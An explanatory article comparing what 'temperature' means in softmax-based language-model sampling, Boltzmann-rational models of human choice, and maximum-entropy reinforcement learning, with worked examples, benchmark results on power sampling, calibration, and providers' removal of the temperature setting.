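# Three meanings of softmax temperature: language-model sampling, human choice noise and maximum-entropy control

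## The softmax formula and the three quantities called temperature

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities, giving larger numbers larger probabilities. Its one adjustable parameter, the temperature, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the largest number. Engineers use the softmax to pick each word of a language model's output. Psychologists and economists use it to describe people who usually, but not always, choose the best of several options. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the softmax describes the best behaviour for a program whose objective includes a bonus for randomness.

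All three fields use the same softmax formula and the word "temperature", but they put different numbers into the formula and have different reasons for including a temperature. A finding about a language model at temperature 0.7 therefore implies nothing, by itself, about a person whose choices fit a softmax with temperature 0.7.

### The formula

Suppose that option i has a score s_i, which can be any real number, and write τ for a temperature of any kind, which must be positive. The softmax gives option i the probability

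$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. In *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, Gao and Pavel (2017) multiply the scores by an inverse temperature, 1/τ. Dividing the scores by the temperature τ gives the same function, and both forms are common.

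Suppose three options, A, B and C, have scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so A's probability is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the exponential, and a temperature of 2 halves them.

| Temperature τ | Inverse 1/τ | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
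| 0.5 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

Entropy, in the last column, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of minus the log-probability,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is the natural one. Entropy is zero when one option is certain. With three options it can reach at most ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

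At a given temperature, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their scores. A is exp((2 − 1)/τ) times as likely as B, or 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6 times as likely at the three temperatures. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same table. With only two options, the softmax is an S-shaped logistic function of the score difference.

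One can also apply the temperature directly to the probabilities, without knowing the scores. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, squaring 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and rescaling gives the row for temperature 0.5.

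The ranking of the options is the same at every positive temperature. As τ falls towards zero, the option with the highest score takes all the probability (options that tie for the top share it), and as τ grows, the probabilities become more equal. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) presents the temperature as a control on entropy, which is correct for a single softmax choice. Mattei and Loureiro show that as the inverse temperature rises, entropy falls at a rate equal to the inverse temperature times the variance of the scores under the current probabilities. If all the scores are equal, the variance is zero and the temperature has no effect. This relationship between temperature and entropy can fail for a whole text that a language model builds token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

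In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that measures how good an outcome or an action is, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Applying the softmax to the scores of the available actions in each situation therefore defines a policy.

### Only the ratio of score to temperature matters

Multiply every score by some positive number c, and multiply the temperature by c as well. The factor cancels:

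$$\frac{c\,s_i}{c\,\tau} = \frac{s_i}{\tau}$$

A temperature has meaning only relative to the units of the scores. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 at temperature 10 give the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. Similarly, if an economist measures value in pounds and finds an inverse temperature of 1, a colleague who measures value in pence will find 0.01 from the same choices, and both results give the same information about the person.

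Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that a "right" temperature is meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed, because choice data reveal only the product of inverse temperature and reward scale. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used algorithm for robot control, uses the same fact to drop the temperature symbol after defining it, since dividing all the rewards by the temperature has the same effect.

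In ordinary reinforcement learning, the units of reward do not affect which policy is best, because the policy with the highest expected reward stays the same if every reward is multiplied by ten. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, point out that this invariance disappears once the objective also rewards entropy, and that a badly chosen temperature can then drastically degrade performance. In the three-option example, doubling the scores while leaving the temperature at 1 raises the probability of A from 0.665 to 0.867.

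Language models are a partial exception. A model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to possible next tokens, equal log-probabilities up to an added constant, so training fixes their scale. At a temperature of 1, any model reproduces the distribution it learned. Human values and a robot's rewards have no comparable fixed scale, so the effect of a temperature of 1 depends on their units.

### Sampling, choice and control

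In language-model sampling, the scores are the logits, and the user or the company serving the model sets the temperature to make the output more varied or more predictable without changing the model itself. Some providers now discourage or prevent users from adjusting it. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature of those models at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on mathematical and reasoning tasks. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the user sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

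In models of human choice, the scores are the values that a person attaches to the options. The temperature measures how unreliably the person's choices follow those values, so an analyst can't set it and has to estimate or assume it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for training language models on human comparisons of pairs of answers. Its formula for the human's choice contains no temperature, which implicitly assumes a temperature of 1. This doesn't worsen the fit for one person, because the rewards can be rescaled to compensate. But it defines the unit of reward by that person's consistency, so a reward gap of 1 is whatever gap makes the person choose the better answer 73% of the time.

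In control, the scores are action values, meaning forecasts of the total reward that follows each action, with a credit for future randomness included. The designer sets the temperature as a price on randomness, usually so that the program explores widely and keeps several good ways of doing a task instead of one. In the version of Haarnoja and colleagues, the policy maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\,\right]$$

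where r_t is the reward at step t, π is the policy, and s_t is the situation that the program is in (here s is no longer a score). With α at 0.5, one extra nat of entropy is worth half a unit of reward. The designer need not pick α by hand: Haarnoja and colleagues also describe a procedure that adjusts it during training until the policy's average entropy matches a target. The designer then chooses the entropy, and the temperature follows from it.

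### The same letters with opposite effects

The literature has no agreed notation, and two of its clashes can reverse the meaning of a result. The first concerns β. In choice models β is usually an inverse temperature, so a higher β means more reliable choices. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight of a penalty on moving away from a reference model, the language model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution lies from another, and the policy that does best under it is

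$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(r(y)/\beta\right)$$

Here β divides the reward, so it acts as a temperature rather than an inverse temperature. Suppose the three scores are rewards and the reference model gives the three options equal probability. With β = 2 as the penalty weight, A has a probability of 0.506, whereas the same value used as an inverse temperature would give it 0.867.

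The letter α also has more than one meaning. In control it is the temperature, and *SACn* (2025), a variant of soft actor-critic, still calls it the temperature parameter. In papers on power sampling, α is an exponent. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample complete outputs from a language model with probability proportional to the model's original probability raised to the power α, and they write the corresponding token-level temperature as τ = 1/α. They also prove that sharpening complete outputs is different from sharpening each token, although the difference doesn't appear in a single choice among three options. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy for exponents from 1 to 16. In the example, an exponent of 16 makes A almost certain, while an entropy weight of 16 gives A a probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.31 for C.

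There are smaller traps as well. Gao and Pavel write the inverse temperature as λ, Mattei and Loureiro write it as β even for language models, and Pitis writes the weight of the KL penalty as 1/β. One letter for each quantity keeps them apart:

| Symbol and name | Scores it acts on | Who fixes it | Unit | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, decoding temperature | Logits of a trained language model | The user or the provider | None | Flatter choice of each token |
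| β, choice precision | Values of the options to a person | Nobody; an analyst estimates or assumes it | 1 per unit of value | More reliable choice of the better option |
| α, entropy weight | Action values in a control problem | The designer, or a tuning procedure | Reward per nat | More random policy |
| λ, KL weight | Rewards of complete answers | The designer of the training run | Reward per nat | Policy closer to the reference model |

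The softmax temperature τ is T in sampling, 1/β in choice models and α in control. The exponent in power sampling can be written as 1/T, so it needs no separate symbol as long as it is clear whether the exponent applies to each token or to the whole output.

### Where the name comes from

The formula is older than any of these uses. In the nineteenth century the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann worked out how likely a system in contact with warm surroundings is to be in each of its possible states, and Josiah Willard Gibbs put the theory into its standard form in a 1902 textbook. The probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the state, T is the physical temperature and k is a constant that converts degrees into units of energy. The score in this case is −E. A cold system is mostly in its lowest-energy states, and heating it spreads the probability over more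 states. In physics the surroundings set the temperature and a thermometer can measure it, but there is no such instrument for the softmax temperature of a person comparing two answers.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce brought the formula into the theory of choice in 1959, starting from the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Mattei and Loureiro recount that, at almost the same time, the statistician David Cox used what amounts to an inverse temperature to test whether the probabilities in a set of yes-or-no predictions were too extreme or too close to 50%.

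The vocabulary of physics entered neural network research with the Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units that Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, designed for problems with many weak constraints. Each unit switches on with a probability given by a logistic curve, whose parameter T "acts like temperature". They used randomness to help the network search. A network that only moves to lower energy gets stuck in mediocre solutions, so they recommended starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually, as a metalworker does when annealing metal. The word "softmax" came a few years later, and Gao and Pavel credit it to John Bridle. It refers to a soft version of "argmax", the operation that picks out the largest entry of a list, although some authors confusingly use the same word for a soft version of the maximum itself.

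Temperature came into use for sampling text from neural language models partly through a blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015). Karpathy trained a small network to predict the next character in the essays of the investor Paul Graham, then varied the softmax temperature while generating text. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 made the samples more confident and conservative, and raising it made them more varied but added spelling mistakes. Very near zero, the network kept repeating the same clause about startups.

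## Decoding temperature in language models

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The sampling program divides these logits by the decoding temperature T, applies the softmax, draws one token at random with the resulting probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the program draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

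Write x_t for the token at position t, x_{<t} for everything before it (including the user's prompt), z_v for the logit of token v, and p for the model's own probabilities, which are the ones at T = 1. The token-level rule is

$$q_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{x_t}/T)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v/T)} = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and the model gives "late" a probability of 0.5, "full" 0.3 and "cancelled" 0.2. At T = 0.5 these become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. At T = 2 they become 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263.

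Many sampling programs also shorten the list of candidate tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, top-p sampling removes "cancelled", whereas temperature alone leaves every token possible.

The scores in this procedure are log-probabilities. "Late" ranks first because it was a common continuation in the model's training text, and a passenger would rank the three words differently. Later stages of training can raise the log-probability of text that people or automatic graders reward, but the sampling program still uses only the resulting probabilities and does not estimate how good an outcome would be.

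The program doesn't maximise anything either, although the tempered probabilities do solve an optimisation problem. Mattei and Loureiro show that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in KL divergence. This result applies to a single softmax and doesn't extend to the text as a whole.

### Tempering tokens and tempering whole outputs

A model's probability for a complete output x is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Whole-sequence tempering raises that product to the power 1/T and normalises once, over all possible outputs:

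$$P_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/T}}$$

It is tempting to think that sampling each token at temperature T does the same thing, and Karan and Du describe this as a common misconception. To see why it is wrong, write Z(x_{<t}) for the denominator of the token-level rule, the sum over v of p(v | x_{<t})^{1/T}. Multiplying the token-level probabilities together gives

$$Q_T(x) = \prod_t \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}{Z(x_{<t})} = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z(x_{<t})}$$

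P_T and Q_T have the same numerator. The denominator of P_T is the same for every output, while the denominator of Q_T is a product of Z's that depends on the tokens in the output. The two distributions can therefore agree only if this product is the same for every possible output, which is generally not true.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, give a small example with two tokens, a and b, and outputs of length two. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After an a, the second token is a with probability 0.9. After a b, the two tokens are equally likely. At T = 0.5, where 1/T = 2, the calculation gives:

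| Output | Model (T = 1) | Each token at T = 0.5 | Whole output at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.540 | 0.684 | 0.777 |
| ab | 0.060 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| ba | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| bb | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| Starts with b | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.213 |

At the first step, token-level sampling squares the probabilities of a and b, 0.6 and 0.4, to get 0.36 and 0.16. After rescaling, b has probability 0.308. Whole-sequence tempering instead squares the probabilities of the complete outputs. The squares sum to 0.54² + 0.06² = 0.295 for outputs starting with a and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for those starting with b, so after rescaling b has a probability of only 0.213.

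In Karan and Du's proof, whole-sequence tempering weights a next token by raising the probability of each possible continuation to a power and then adding the results. Token-level sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to that power. The total does not depend on how the probability was divided among the continuations, so a token that leads to many outputs of middling probability keeps more weight than it would under whole-sequence tempering.

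Token-level sampling is still the standard method because it takes little computation. Whole-sequence tempering would need a sum over every possible output, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible outputs of just ten tokens.

### Temperature zero and the most probable output

Division by zero is undefined, so software treats T = 0 as an instruction to take the token with the highest logit at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In the example with a and b, greedy decoding finds the most probable output, aa. It fails to find the most probable output in another two-token model, which Mattei and Loureiro built to study entropy, with tokens 0 and 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second token is 1 with probability 0.51 after a 1, but with probability 0.01 after a 0.

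Greedy decoding picks 1 at both steps, and the output 11 has probability 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.260. The output 00 has probability 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.485, nearly twice as high. Greedy decoding misses 00 because 1 is slightly more likely at the first step, even though the probability of starting with 1 is then split almost evenly between 10 and 11.

A user who lowers the temperature to get the model's most probable answer can end up seeing that answer less often, even when T is well above zero. As T falls from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, the probability that token-level sampling produces the most probable answer, 00, falls from 0.485 to 0.450 and then to 0.401. Whole-sequence tempering at T = 0.2 would produce it with a probability of 0.925.

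Karan and Du connect this to reasoning failures. In a long solution, a few early tokens can determine whether the rest succeeds, and a token may have a high next-token probability because many mediocre continuations follow it.

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical outputs on a commercial service. Rounding errors in parallel arithmetic can vary from run to run, and when two logits are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which token is chosen and therefore the text that follows.

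### Lowering the temperature can raise the entropy

For a single softmax, a higher temperature means more entropy unless all the scores are equal. Mattei and Loureiro show that the same is true of most other reasonable measures of spread. For a text of several tokens, the total entropy is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of what follows:

$$H(x_1, x_2) = H(x_1) + \sum_{x_1} q_T(x_1)\, H(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

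Temperature changes the second term in two ways. It changes the entropy of each possible second step, and it also changes how often the text arrives at each of them. In the model with tokens 0 and 1, these effects pull in opposite directions:

| T | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of first token | Average entropy of second token | Total entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |
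| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.688 | 0.378 | 1.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
| 0.05 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.427 | 1.046 |

(One row appears not to add up because of rounding.) The total entropy rises as the temperature falls from T = 0.5 to T = 0.1, where the output is slightly more varied than at T = 1. After a 0, the second token is almost certain to be 0, so it adds almost no entropy. After a 1, the second token is nearly equally likely to be 0 or 1, which adds almost 0.69 nats. Lowering the temperature makes 1 more common as the first token, so more outputs include this uncertain second choice. The total falls for good only at very low temperatures, when one option after a 1 becomes much more likely than the other.

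Something similar could happen in ordinary text. A model might open its reply either with a stock apology, which always continues the same way, or with a story, which can continue in many ways. If the story is slightly more probable, lowering the temperature will produce more stories, and the replies as a whole may become more varied.

Whole-sequence tempering applies one softmax over complete outputs, so it does not have this quirk. In the same model, its entropy at T = 0.2 is only 0.32 nats.

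The reversal is small, about 0.02 nats, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters for real language models. But they see a connection with a 2024 experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found only a very weak correlation between temperature and the creativity of a model's writing.

### Does a lower temperature make a model more rational?

Temperature does not measure the noise between a language model's judgement and its answers, although people sometimes describe a low temperature as making a model more rational. If it did, lowering T should improve accuracy on any task where the model has some competence. In a model of human choice whose scores are the true values of the options, less noise never lowers the average value of what the person picks.

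Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested small models with publicly available weights on 200 competition mathematics problems from the MATH500 dataset, with four answers per problem from each model. Lowering T from 1 to 0.25 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.9 percentage points, from 50.3% to 70.1%, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base by 13.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Accuracy did not change for deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had already been trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That model solved 47% of the problems, so it had room to improve.

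Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) made the same comparison on three models in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They used all 500 MATH500 problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions on which guessing scores 25%. They switched off top-k and top-p so that only the temperature would differ.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling (%) | T = 0.25 (%) | Change (points) |
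|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | MATH500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | +24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | +2.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GPQA Diamond | 28.6 | 31.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond | 35.9 | 35.1 | −0.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA Diamond | 29.1 | 29.4 | +0.3 |

The big gains are all in mathematics and in models that had little further training after they learned to predict text. Two made-up questions suggest why, if we treat the whole answer as a single softmax choice. On the first, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each of six wrong answers 0.1. Lowering T from 1 to 0.25 raises the success rate from 40% to 98%, because the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one. On the second, the right answer again has a probability of 0.4, but a single wrong answer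 has the remaining 0.6. The same change in T then cuts the success rate from 40% to 16%.

A lower temperature therefore reduces occasional errors when the model's most likely answer is right, but makes errors more frequent when that answer is wrong. If a test mixes questions where the model favors the right answer with questions where it favors a wrong answer equally strongly, the average score may not change, even though the answers to individual questions become much more predictable. The flat scores on GPQA Diamond are compatible with this, although Talwar and colleagues didn't break their results down by question.

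The models did become more consistent at lower temperature. At T = 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 82% of the problems at least once in four attempts, and on average 61% of its attempts on those problems were right. At T = 0.25 it solved slightly more problems at least once, 85%, and 83% of its attempts on them were right. These shares follow from the accuracy figures that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report.

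Lowering the temperature may reduce the share of problems that a sharper model solves at least once in four attempts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained three copies of this model to favour its own more probable answers. Lowering T to 0.25 raised the trained copies' average accuracy from 73.1% to 79.8%, but the share of problems solved at least once fell from 88.8% to 86.7%. The drop is small enough to be chance, though one would expect a drop as the four attempts become more alike.

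A lower T reliably favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. How much that improves the answers depends on the model's training and the kind of mistake it tends to make. None of this fits the idea that temperature just adds noise to a sound judgement. There is also reason to be careful with the largest numbers, because Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues warn that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to whether its answers are correct, so it may be unusually easy to improve.

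### Power sampling and the October 2026 critique

If tempering one token at a time is a short-sighted substitute for tempering whole sequences, sampling from the tempered sequence distribution might work better. Karan and Du approximate this by repeated revision. Their program drafts a block of text, picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that accounts for each version's probability under the tempered distribution. After a fixed number of revisions, it moves on to the next block. With enough revisions, the results would follow the tempered distribution exactly. They report that the method nearly matches, and sometimes beats, reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions, without any training.

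Later programs use a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. They generate multiple candidate outputs in parallel, dropping those that passed through positions where the model was unsure and copying those where it was confident throughout. With 16 candidates, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 250 MATH500 problems from 66.8% to 79.2%.

Talwar and colleagues accept that these methods raise scores but dispute the explanation, because they found that neither method meaningfully samples from the tempered distribution. They ran the revision method for 400 steps and found that it becomes a hill-climber as 1/T grows, accepting more probable rewrites and rejecting the rest. The population method started with 64 candidates, but their effective number, which discounts candidates with negligible weight, fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, the surviving candidates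 shared only six distinct beginnings.

They then tried a cruder method, which generated several answers at T = 0.25 and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. On MATH500, this method scored 67.2%, 77.0% and 43.8% with the three models in the table above, compared with 70.6%, 76.9% and 46.6% for the population method. On GPQA Diamond, it did slightly better than the population method with all three. Most of the benefit seems to come from picking probable answers, which doesn't require the tempered distribution.

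To test the tempered distribution itself, they trained models to produce it directly. Here an objective does appear. If λ is the weight of a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the reward that leads to whole-sequence tempering is

$$r(x) = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{T} - 1\right)\ln p(x)$$

The reward for an output is a constant times its log-probability under the original model. A model that maximised this objective perfectly would write outputs to which the original model assigns high probability, but they would not necessarily be correct.

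Results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, the best scores of any method. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the 46.6% it reached with the population method. Qwen2.5-7B-Base ended up giving answers too short to be useful.

The collapse occurs because every extra token multiplies the probability of an output by a number no greater than one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular ten-token answer is 2.9 times as probable as a particular twenty-token answer. Whole-sequence tempering at T = 0.25 increases that ratio to 68. Talwar and colleagues point out that the approximate methods avoid this problem because they don't reach their target distribution.

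Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, writing in the same month, had more success training models towards whole-sequence tempering. Their trained model scored 78.5% on MATH500 with a single answer, against 70.1% for the untrained model at the same temperature of 0.25. But their procedure includes a correction that stops a candidate from gaining weight by finishing early. A smaller model also absorbed only part of the intended sharpening, with a measured exponent of at most 2.02 against a target of 4. So the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Moving part of the way towards the tempered distribution, with some protection against short answers, can help a good deal.

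Talwar and colleagues found a similar pattern for diversity. With an exponent of 1.5 and many attempts at each problem, their trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved more MATH500 problems at least once than the original model did. Stronger sharpening reduced the number solved.

### The temperature that calibrates a classifier

Machine-learning engineers also use the word temperature for a number that corrects overconfidence. A classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, outputs a probability for each label. It is well calibrated if the labels to which it gives 80% turn out to be right about 80% of the time. Large neural networks often claim more certainty than their record supports. The usual remedy, an old method that Guo and colleagues advocated for neural networks in a 2017 paper, is to divide the logits by a temperature fitted to n fresh examples x_i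 with known labels y_i:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Temperature can be fitted by choosing the value that makes the true labels most probable. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier assigns 95% probability to its preferred label for each of 100 photographs and is right on 80 of them. The gap between its two logits is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A probability of 80% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so the fitted temperature is 2.94/1.39, or about 2.1. Dividing the logits by this temperature leaves the classifier's choices unchanged but lowers its confidence to 80%, which matches its accuracy.

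If the classifier makes no mistakes on the fresh examples, the formula has no minimum and pushes T towards zero, which makes the classifier completely certain. A perfect score on a small set of examples may be luck, so it doesn't justify that certainty. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

Calibration and decoding both divide the logits by a temperature, but the examples determine the right temperature for calibration, while there is no single right temperature for a person who wants a livelier poem. An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1 for its probabilities to match how often it is right, yet a user of the same model may get more correct solutions at 0.25.

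Engineers can calibrate language models in this way too, either on the next token or on answers to questions. According to Mattei and Loureiro, models are fairly well calibrated on both after their initial training on text, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning tend to worsen their calibration. A decoding temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whether or not they are well calibrated.

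### Providers withdraw the setting

For years, temperature was one of the first settings developers encountered when using a language model through an API. The main providers have since restricted or removed it.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* told developers to set either temperature or top-p for Claude Opus 4.1, but not both, and Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tightened the restriction in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports that any value other than the default for temperature, top-p or top-k produces an error, and advises developers to steer the style of the output through the prompt instead. Requests sent through an intermediary may behave differently. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists the three settings as ignored for Opus 4.7.

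The restriction still applies to Anthropic's newest models. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, from November 2026, tells developers to omit all three settings and warns that some values cause an error, but gives no reason for the instruction.

In less than a year, Google went from advising developers to keep Gemini 3 at its default temperature to withdrawing the setting. It deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The change applies to those two models and to every later Gemini model, including Gemini 4 Argon, released in October. The two July models ignore the settings, and Google has announced that future generations will return an error. Google doesn't explain the decision. It advises developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the system instruction,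 the standing text that guides a model's behavior.

The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. In a bug report for the website software Drupal, the user siva01 logged an error in which a model in the GPT-5 family rejected top-p as an unsupported parameter, and also reported that temperature settings were unsupported for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This establishes some restriction on those older models, but not the reason for it or what OpenAI's current models accept.

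Google and Anthropic now offer a different control, which changes how much text a model works through before it answers. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes a setting for the maximum depth of the model's reasoning, and Anthropic has a comparable setting called effort. Neither setting corresponds to anything in the softmax formula, and a developer can't use either to reproduce the effect of changing the temperature.

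Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting instead of rejecting it, so a scientist who sends T = 0 gets no error message and might publish results "at temperature zero" that came from the default. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because whoever runs the model also runs the softmax. All the accuracy experiments described above used open-weight models.

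## Boltzmann rationality: temperature as a model of human choice

In a statistical model of human choice, the temperature is an unknown parameter. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers use the model to infer what people value from what they choose.

The model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person facing a set of options C picks option c with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

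This is the softmax again, with scores from the person's reward function r and the choice precision β as the inverse temperature.

The formula runs from rewards to choices, but an observer usually knows the choice and wants the reward. The observer therefore treats the formula as a likelihood, meaning the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and reverses it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c, C) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

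P(r) is the observer's belief in each candidate reward function before seeing the choice.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a robot can interpret many kinds of behaviour this way, including some that don't look like choices. The robot has to decide which options the person had and what each would mean for its own behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to make it stand still from then on rather than let it finish what it was doing, so the robot can treat the switch as a comparison between those two futures. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" stands for all the routes that avoid the rug, and its score is their average reward. If the robot guesses the set of options wrongly, its inference can be wrong even if the formula is right.

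### One update with two precisions

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a commuter is hurried or thrifty, and initially considers the two equally likely. A hurried commuter gets a reward of 2 from taking the train and 0 from the coach, while a thrifty one gets 0 from the train and 1 from the coach. The commuter takes the train on Monday and the coach on Tuesday.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
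| Probability of the train if hurried | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| Probability of the train if thrifty | 0.378 | 0.119 |
| Belief in "hurried" after Monday | 0.659 | 0.892 |
| Belief in "hurried" after Tuesday | 0.456 | 0.144 |

At β = 0.5, the belief after Monday's journey is 0.731/(0.731 + 0.378), or 0.659. At β = 2, the same journey is stronger evidence, because a thrifty person would rarely take the train. Tuesday's journey then almost reverses the conclusion, because a hurried person would take the coach less than 2% of the time. At β = 0.5, the two journeys nearly cancel out.

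Jeon and colleagues also describe the limit of very large β, where each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must have at least as much reward as every other. Under that constraint, the commuter's two days would rule out both candidates. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so the observer would learn nothing from any choice. The precision thus determines how strong the evidence from each choice is, and an observer who assumes the wrong precision will draw the wrong conclusions from the data.

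### Luce's axiom

Why should the probabilities be exponential in the reward? The oldest argument is the axiom that Luce published in 1959, which concerns what happens when an option disappears. Suppose a person offered coffee, tea or milk picks coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and milk 10%. If the milk runs out, the axiom keeps the odds of coffee to tea at 2 to 1, so the person now picks coffee 66.7% of the time and tea 33.3%. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In symbols, if S is a smaller menu taken from the full menu C,

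$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_C(i)}{\sum_{j \in S} P_C(j)}$$

Luce proved that choices obey the axiom exactly when each option i can be given a positive number v_i such that the person picks it with probability v_i divided by the sum of the v's on the menu. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that the choices determine these numbers only up to a common factor. For the three drinks, 6, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 60, 30 and 10.

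The axiom does not require an exponential. A person who picks options in proportion to their rewards also obeys it, with v_i equal to the reward. Given rewards of 2 and 1, that person picks the better option 67% of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards lowers this to 50.2%, whereas a softmax with β = 1 gives 73% in both cases.

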